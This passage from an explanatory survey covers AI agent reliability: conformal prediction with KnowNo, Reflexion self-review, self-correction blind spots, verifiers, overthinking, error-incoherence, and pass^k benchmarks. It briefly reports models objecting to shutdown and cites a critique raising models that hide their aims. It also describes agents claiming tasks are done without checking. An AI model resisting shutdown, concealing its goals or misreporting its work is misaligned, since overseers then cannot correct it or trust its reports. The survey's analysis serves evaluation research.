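3. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model was badly wrong.
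4. For a target success rate of 85%, they sort the scores from low to high and take the 341st as the threshold q.

In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.8, the cutoff is 20%. If the plastic bowl gets 55% and the metal one 30%, the robot keeps both and asks. If only one option remains, it acts.

The number 341 is 401 × 0.85, rounded up. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of being among the lowest 341, which keeps the correct option in the set. This holds however poor the model's probabilities are, because a worse model leaves more options in the set, which leads to more requests for help. In practice, Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky set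 of 400 examples.

For tasks with several steps, they score each complete sequence by the lowest probability the correct option received at any step, and set the threshold from those scores. The guarantee then covers the whole sequence without assuming the steps are independent.

In 50 trials, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when the arm never asked for help. KnowNo asked in 92% of the trials and at 58% of the steps, less often than a simpler method with the same planning success, which asked in every trial and at 72% of the steps. Much of KnowNo's reliability still came from the person's help.

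The guarantee depends on new situations resembling the calibration examples. An airline that calibrated its agent in an ordinary week could not rely on the guarantee during a storm, when customers make different requests. The guarantee is also an average, so an agent could meet an 85% target while failing every time on a rare type of ticket. Finally, it requires that the robot can carry out the correct option and that the person always picks that option when it is in the set, which a customer who doesn't know the fare rules cannot be relied on to do.

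KnowNo also takes the target as given. In the refund example, a 15% error rate would cost about 15 per customer, three times as much as asking every customer. Ding and colleagues' later method also estimates confidence separately from choosing the action. It takes costs into account but offers no comparable guarantee. The guarantee is hard to extend to general agents because, as Lin and colleagues note, conformal prediction assumes that its examples are interchangeable, and steps that depend on one another violate that assumption. Treating a whole run as one example avoids this problem, but the developer then needs hundreds of labelled runs, and new ones whenever the tools or the customers change.

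## Self-review and longer thinking as ways to fix mistakes

An agent with nobody to ask can still check its own work, either by reviewing a finished attempt and trying again or by thinking for longer before it answers. Either method may fix a mistake, but it may also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so its value depends on how often each happens.

### Reflexion and its success signal

Reflexion, the best-known plan-act-reflect loop, lets an agent learn from failed attempts without changing the model's parameters:

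1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a short lesson.
4. The scaffold stores the lesson, keeping at most the last three, and the agent starts the task again with these lessons in its context.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of tries. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a lamp. It took the mug from a desk that had a lamp, then went to another desk and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. In its lesson, the agent noted the right desk, and its second attempt succeeded. With repeated attempts, Shinn and colleagues' agent completed 130 of 134 games. An agent that restarted without lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

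The lessons helped, but they depended on a signal of success from outside the model. ALFWorld reports when a task is complete, and a rule stopped any attempt that ran past 30 actions or kept repeating the same action. On HotpotQA, a program compared each answer with the correct one and marked it right or wrong for the agent. The agent never saw the correct answer, but it retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its score could not fall.

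The programming experiments show more directly how much the signal matters. The agent wrote up to six tests and ran its code against them. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% on its own and 68% with Reflexion. It still solved 60% when it had the tests but no written lessons. With the lessons but no tests, it solved only 52%, apparently because it kept editing code that already worked. These figures are rough, since each 8-point gap is only four problems.

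Poor tests can mislead the agent too. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, code that passed the agent's own tests was wrong only 1.4% of the time, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% of the code that passed was wrong, 59% of the code that failed was right, and Reflexion lowered the score from 80% to 77%.

Developers still use the self-review loop. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version that runs the evaluator after every action instead of after a whole attempt, so the agent can learn from a mistake before the task is over.

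### Reviewing without the signal

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, review its answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, they used the known correct answer to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

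| Model and test | One answer | Review, stopping when right | Two reviews, no outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Even the gains in the third column are weak evidence of the quality of the reviews. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so if only wrong answers were replaced, each with a random guess among the options not yet tried, two rounds would fix half of the errors. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, so identifying the wrong answers could account for nearly all of its gain.

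Some of the losses are also uncertain. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each set, so it lost four questions on CommonSenseQA and 13 on GSM8K. The size of the loss depended on the wording of the review prompt. Llama-2 first scored 62% on GSM8K, then 43.5% after one review with one prompt and 58% with another. No prompt in these experiments raised the score.

Self-Refine, another method from 2023, has a model criticise and rewrite its own text. On a task of writing text under set constraints, its developers reported that the method raised the model's score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues found that the review prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When they wrote a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any review, and self-review lowered this to 75.1. The original gain therefore came at least partly from clearer instructions.

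Planning gives a cleaner test, because a program can check every plan. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's reviews of its own solutions with those of a sound verifier, a program that accepts only correct solutions. The problems included the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, where it must give connected points different colours. They used 100 problems of each kind and up to 15 rounds.

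| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 reviews itself | Verifier reports only that it is wrong | Verifier names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, verifier picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld, renamed | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-review did badly at graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. The review loop therefore discarded good answers and often ended on a worse one. In a test on 500 proposed colourings, GPT-4 judged 72% correctly, less than the 76% it would have got by rejecting them all.

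Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters and that the model is mainly a source of guesses for the verifier to choose from. Three of the four tasks fit that conclusion, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. Fresh attempts also solved fewer graphs than GPT-4's 16% success rate per attempt would suggest, because some graphs were much harder than others. If each attempt had had an independent 16% chance of solving any graph, 15 attempts would have solved 93% of them, but they solved 40%.

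### When a review pays off

A short calculation shows how the same review can help one agent and harm another. Let a be the agent's accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that a review corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. After one review, the accuracy is

a′ = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose the reviewer corrects half of all errors and spoils 5% of correct answers. Out of 100 tasks, the results would be:

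| Right before review | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| 95 | 90.25 | 2.5 | 92.75 |

The weak agent gains 17 points and the strong one loses about 2, because the strong agent has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. Review leaves accuracy unchanged when a = c/(c + s), or about 91%. If the rates stay the same, further reviews move both agents towards 91%, just as recovery from errors led to a stable share of time on track in Miranda's model. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, this reviewer would help only if it spoiled fewer than about one correct answer in 200.

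Self-review does not automatically help a weak agent. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 43.5%, so the review changed at least 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% in its first round. If the review corrected no wrong answers, it spoiled only about 4% of the right ones. A sound verifier avoids this loss because it never sends a correct answer back for revision, so s, the share of right answers spoiled, is zero.

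### The same error in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it cannot recognise it, or because it could but does not. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model typically corrects the sum. If the researcher writes the same line into the model's own answer, the model may simply stop there. Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

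blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for errors in its own answers than for errors in users' messages. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own answers would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

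These figures do not measure how often models miss their own errors. When Tsui collected such errors and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may not have known how to fix the rest. A user's message also calls for a reply in a way that a finished answer does not, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of who wrote the error.

Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct themselves and needed only a prompt to do so. But every answer in this test contained an error, so the experiment doesn't measure how many right answers "Wait" would make wrong.

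Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found less of a problem in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in the chains-of-thought of openly available models, and the models corrected many of them, even without training in long reasoning. The error's position may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), later work found that success at correcting an error does not consistently rise or fall with how deeply the error is embedded in the reasoning.

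Based on Tsui's finding, a scaffold could present an agent's draft to a second copy of the model as someone else's work. The gain would probably be modest, given the low rate for natural errors. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over the same number of answers scored 88.2%.

### Training models to correct themselves

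Tsui traces the blind spot to training data, in which people usually write polished answers without false starts. In five ordinary training sets, the typical example contained no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. The improvement extended to mathematics, although almost none of the examples were mathematical.

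Reinforcement learning can produce such corrections without anyone writing them. Suppose a model makes a mistake early in one chain-of-thought, corrects it and reaches the right answer, while in another it starts correctly, changes course and ends up wrong. Rewarding correct final answers, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, makes the first kind of chain more probable and the second less so, which should raise c and lower s in the notation above. This training uses the known answers that GPT-4 lacked when it reviewed its own work, and the model can later correct itself in the same way on problems where nobody knows the answer.

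Reasoning models had a small blind spot in Tsui's tests, or even a negative one, meaning they corrected errors in their own text slightly more often than errors in a user's. Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own text with thinking turned off and 89.4% with it turned on. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models stopped repeating their earlier mistakes when they reasoned before each answer.

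The results of 2023 and early 2024 therefore no longer justify the claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning. How well the newest closed models correct themselves is harder to judge, because Tsui's test requires writing part of the model's answer for it, which most of them do not support. Better training has not made self-review dependable in open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that recent models relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

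### Pairing the model with a verifier

The other remedy is to have something outside the model judge whether a plan succeeds. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed the LLM-Modulo design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model proposes a complete plan, and a set of outside critics checks it. Each critic may cover only one kind of requirement. If any critic finds a fault, the scaffold reports the fault to the model, which proposes a new plan. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies this design to travel planning by turning a benchmark's scoring rules into critics. The loop runs until all critics accept the plan, up to ten rounds.

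For the flight change, separate critics could check the ticket type, the fare and the card before the payment. This works for a real customer because the failed attempts are only drafts, whereas Reflexion produces its lessons after an attempt has failed.

A verifier guarantees only what it checks, so it cannot enforce a vague preference such as "a flight that isn't too early". It also cannot make the model find a good plan. With a sound verifier, GPT-4 still failed on more than half of the graphs, although the system could report that it had no valid answer instead of returning a wrong one.

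Newer models make better use of such feedback. GPT-5-Thinking solved more than twice as many sliding-tile puzzles when it could retry with feedback from software. The computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof is the most impressive example of models working with an outside check. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a proof checker can fully check whether a formal proof is valid.

### Thinking for longer

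A reasoning model can review its work within a single chain-of-thought, so a larger reasoning budget gives it more room for corrections. Larger budgets usually raise accuracy. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), they improved the tested models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They can also help agents. In a 2025 experiment described below, OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified at low reasoning effort and 29.1% at high effort.

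On some tasks, however, accuracy falls as the amount of reasoning grows, which researchers call inverse scaling. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for such tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest, the model has to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also includes irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80% when it was code.

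The reasoning shows the models trying to use every detail in the prompt, and sometimes considering the simple answer before going back to the distraction. They also reacted to familiar wording. One question imitated the birthday paradox, a well-known puzzle about shared birthdays, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models recognised the puzzle and attempted its complicated solution. In one set-up, OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractions made the puzzle harder to recognise.

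In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Adding examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. The longer reasoning had apparently produced plausible theories that the model could not test without the examples.

Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They asked models for a particular amount of reasoning, and they also had models answer each question five times and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. The second method gave more striking results. On the fruit question with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer. But this method gives weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model may write more when its reasoning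 has already gone wrong. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, longer answers were consistently worse, but asking for more reasoning had mixed effects.

These tasks are deliberate traps, and the same study found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Whether longer reasoning hurts accuracy also depends on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the reasoning process as well as the answer, longer reasoning improved its accuracy. The best version used only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, so this is weak evidence about the much longer chains that agents write.

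Still, a model's behaviour can change with its reasoning budget, so tests at one budget may miss behaviour that appears at another. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed no objection in 60% of its answers without long reasoning and 47% with it, while o3 changed slightly in the opposite direction.

### Deliberating instead of acting

Longer thinking can also delay the action that would give an agent its answer. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting feedback from its environment. They describe three forms: the agent keeps planning without acting, issues several dependent actions at once without waiting for results, or stops after concluding from its reasoning alone that the task is finished or hopeless. An example of the third would be an airline agent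 that reports a flight as changed because it assumes the update tool worked.

"The Danger of Overthinking" analyzed about 4,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from 19 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each run for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10 without being told whether the fix had worked. Models with higher average scores solved fewer problems. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, although DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training.

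The correlation does not establish that overthinking caused the failures. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that smaller models fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures, which would make overthinking partly a result of failure. The score is still useful for choosing between runs. Taking two low-effort runs of o1 per problem and picking the one with less overthinking raised its success rate from 21.0% to 27.3%, at a cost of $800. A single high-effort run per problem reached 29.1% for $1,400.

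o1 overthought slightly less when it reasoned more, with an overthinking score of 2.4 at high effort compared with 2.8 at low effort. The way it called tools made a bigger difference. When the model used its built-in format for tool calls instead of writing them as ordinary text, its overthinking score fell to 1.05 and it solved 47.7% of the problems. On a separate test of tool use, the same change brought a gain of only five points, so the format alone may not explain such a large improvement. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, when few had much training in using tools, and newer agents may balance thinking and acting better.

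### Consistent errors and erratic ones

Higher average accuracy does not necessarily make an agent steadier. *The Hot Mess of AI* separates errors that a model makes every time from errors that vary between runs. Its researchers ran the same model on the same task, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

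error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

The two airline agents from the earlier example are each right 80% of the time, but one always fails on bookings with two passengers and the other fails at random. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, an agent that handles a given booking correctly with probability p has an error of 1 − p, which splits into a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The table also includes an agent that fails at random but is right 99% of the time.

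| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails with two passengers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails at random, 80% right | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Fails at random, 99% right | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Hägele and colleagues apply this squared measure to programming tasks, where each run passes or fails a list of tests. For multiple-choice questions, where the models give each option a probability, the researchers use a measure of distance between sets of probabilities. They report that other measures gave similar patterns.

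Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models all became more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers compared runs of the same question that used more reasoning than usual with runs that used less. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same. Programming runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

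Larger reasoning budgets had the opposite effect, slightly reducing incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because they left more room for backtracking. A long chain is therefore a warning sign mainly when it is much longer than the model's usual chain for that question. A scaffold could flag such runs, although the study did not test this.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Total error fell in both cases. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these transformers grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the correct goal sooner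 than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number but left bias unchanged. Averaging is a form of voting, so an agent can use it only before an action takes effect.

### Criticism of the "hot mess"

The study's broader conclusion drew more criticism than its measurements did. In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues wrote that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". They argued that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

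RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a ratio cannot support this. A model can have high incoherence because both kinds of error are tiny, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. In the table above, for example, the agent that is right 99% of the time is the most incoherent of the three but also by far the most reliable. RobertM also argues that the paper assumes models do not deliberately hide their aims. This objection is fair too, because tests with known right answers would not reveal a model that hid its aims but answered correctly.

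A comment under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that agents are completing ever longer tasks, which seems hard to reconcile with growing incoherence. The two are compatible as *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the word, because an agent can fail less often while its remaining failures become less predictable. The plain term "incoherence" in the paper's ICLR abstract made this confusion likely. Another version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

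The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that sorting questions by reasoning length is not enough to establish the paper's conclusion. Comparing runs on the same question answers part of this objection because the difficulty stays fixed. It does not show that length causes incoherence, since a run may be long because it has already gone wrong. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but says the measure combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

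Separating errors that vary between runs from errors that repeat is useful to agent developers even without the conclusion about misalignment. When failures vary, a fresh attempt often succeeds, and a verifier can pick out the attempt that worked. More attempts won't help an agent that misreads the same fare rule every time, so the fix has to be a corrected rule, better training or a software check. The error-incoherence figure indicates which kind of repair to try, but developers also need the total error to judge the size of the problem.

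## Measuring reliability with repeated runs, disturbances and confidence reports

A developer has to run the same tasks several times to find out whether an agent's failures repeat or vary. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 90%, but if each task is run eight times, A gets all eight runs right on only 43% of tasks (0.9⁸), while B does so on 90%.

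B's steadiness helps only if the operator knows which tasks B fails and can pass them to a person. If eight customers make randomly chosen requests and nobody sorts them first, both agents have a 43% chance of serving all eight correctly.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures express the difference. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For k = 8, A scores almost 100% on pass@k and 43% on pass^k, while B scores 90% on both. pass@k suits work where a verifier can pick out a successful attempt, such as code with a thorough test suite. For an agent that charges cards, pass^k is more suitable because every attempt has to succeed.

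If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the usual estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

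Squaring the observed 80% instead also gives 64%, but this method overestimates on average. If the true success rate is 80%, squaring the rate observed in five runs gives 67% on average, while the correct value is 64%. Averaging the success rate over all tasks and raising that to the power k is a worse mistake, because it treats every task as equally hard. It would give B a pass^8 of 43% instead of 90%.

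Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024 to measure how often an agent completes the same task in all of k runs. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer and words the same request differently in each run, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but fewer than 25% in all eight runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

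### Three attempts at everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large test with repeated runs. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. Most tasks begin with a folder of about 190 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. To pass, an agent must meet every criterion for correctness and safety. The December version covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts, up from 12 models and 53,100 attempts in the November preprint. The agents ran in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each setting.

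| Model | Passed a single attempt | Passed all three | Chance that two more attempts pass after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Hy4 | 49.3% | 27.9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

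The last column is the third divided by the second. It estimates how likely an agent that has just done a task correctly is to do it correctly twice more. For the leading models, this is about three in four. The models also rank differently on single attempts and sets of three. GPT-6.2 Astra passed fewer single attempts than GPT-6.1 Sol but slightly more sets of three, and Claude Opus 5.5 likewise ranked below Hy4 on single attempts but above it on sets of three.

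GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1% of the sets. It passed all three in about 49%, had mixed results in 26% and failed all three in 25%.

The scaffold also affected repeatability. GPT-6.1 Sol passed all three attempts on 50.0% of tasks in the Hermes scaffold and on 35.0% in Claude Code. Among the five highest-scoring models, changing the scaffold typically moved the single-attempt pass rate by 9.6 points, slightly more than changing the model did. More reasoning effort usually raised the pass rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, but Gemini 4 Carbon's fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. A reliability figure therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold at a particular level of reasoning effort.

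Other benchmarks now build on τ-bench or use its pass^k measure. According to Koc and colleagues, τ²-bench extends the customer-service format to 279 tasks, and APEX-Agents reports pass^8 on 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law.

### Consistency without success

pass^k combines two things, how often an agent succeeds and how steady it is. Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure steadiness separately. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA's 165 general assistance tasks and on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. The protocol called for five runs of every task, five paraphrases of each request, faults injected into 20% of tool calls, and changes to the format of data and tools.

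Their main measure of consistency is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Over many runs, agent B would get 1 and agent A 0.64. An agent that failed every task every time would also get 1, because the measure deliberately ignores which outcome the agent repeats.

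Using only a few runs makes erratic agents look more reliable than they are. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but it would average 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three, because chance sometimes produces several equal outcomes in a row.

Two further measures compare an agent's actions across runs. One compares how often the agent uses each kind of action, and the other compares the order. Suppose an airline agent looks up the booking, searches for flights, asks the customer and updates the booking, then swaps the first two steps in the next run. The mix of actions is identical and scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of four steps, so the order scores 0.5. In the tests, agents repeated the mix much more closely than the order. Rabanser and colleagues read this as a sign of unstable planning, but the order of two look-ups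 often makes no difference to the customer.

The last part of consistency is resource use. On GAIA tasks, which require open-ended web searches, the number of tokens and tool calls varied widely between runs of the same task. This makes an agent hard to budget for even if its answers are right.

### Faults, formats and rewording

Robustness is measured by a simple ratio:

robustness = success rate under the disturbance / normal success rate, with a maximum of 1.

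An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. The score is capped at 1, so luck can only lower the score of an agent that the disturbance does not affect, and such an agent will tend to score slightly under 1.

The first disturbance is a tool fault, such as a time-out, a server error or an incomplete reply. Agents handled these very well. On the team's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents average 0.97 for faults, compared with 0.95 for changed formats and 0.86 for paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but struggle with rephrased requests.

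The design of the fault test makes this comparison less surprising. According to the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so although 20% of calls are faulty, an agent sees a fault in only about 2% of them. In a task with ten calls, it would see no faults about 80% of the time. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents would manage during a real outage.

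For the format test, Rabanser and colleagues rename fields, write 14:00 as 2:00 PM or wrap a reply in an extra layer of data. The information stays the same, and the software translates renamed inputs back before it executes a call. These changes resemble a routine software update, though the researchers acknowledge that real systems change in many ways the test leaves out.

For the paraphrase test, GPT-4o rewrites each request as a hurried user might type it. A question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower becomes "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Some of the published examples change more than the style. One rewrite of that question names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. In an example from a stronger setting, three checked bags become three bags that the customer will "have with me", which could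 mean hand luggage. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from changes in meaning, and a fair test would need people to confirm that each paraphrase still has the same correct answer.

Rewording hurt agents more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that having only a few tools in the airline tasks limits how far an agent can go wrong after a misreading, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a completely different web search.

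### Asking the agent how sure it is

An agent that fails one time in five is much easier to use if it flags which results to check. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues prompt the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They chose this simple method because it also works with closed models.

They score the answers in three ways. The first is calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. They sort the tasks into groups with similar confidence and calculate

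calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. If an agent is 95% confident on 60 of 100 tasks but succeeds on only 75% of them, and is 60% confident on the other 40 and succeeds on 60%, its score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.88.

The second is discrimination, which takes every pair of one success and one failure and counts how often the agent was more confident in the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third, the Brier score, covers both properties:

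Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Most statisticians leave out the subtraction from 1, so that lower is better, but in this version higher is better.

Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. The two made-up agents below are both right 80% of the time.

| What the agent reports | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
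|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% when it is right, 30% when it is wrong | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a reviewer decide which results to check. The second is slightly miscalibrated, yet a reviewer who checked only its low-confidence results would find every mistake. Both agents report their confidence after the work is done, so a reviewer can use the reports to find a doubtful refund but not to stop the agent from paying it. To prevent a mistake, the agent needs a good confidence estimate before it acts, when overconfidence can still lead to a bad plan.

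### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table below compares three models on the 26 airline tasks. The figures come from the dashboard page *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
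| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Runs without a rule violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from this score because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does serious damage in the remaining 1%. They multiply the rate of violations by the average severity of violations and report the result separately.

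The success rate almost quadrupled while outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83. This is weaker support than it seems for the paper's main finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, because the two consistency scores describe very different agents. The published figures fit three runs per task, not the five in the protocol (79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs). If there were three runs, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it failed most tasks every time. It succeeded in all three runs on at most three tasks, compared with 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2 and 18 or 19 for GPT-5.5.

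Dependable success on the airline tasks, measured by pass^3, rose from at most 12% to about 70% in two years. An airline would care far more about that rise than about the small change in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues are right that agents have become only slightly more consistent, but pass^k is also needed to judge whether they have become more dependable at this job.

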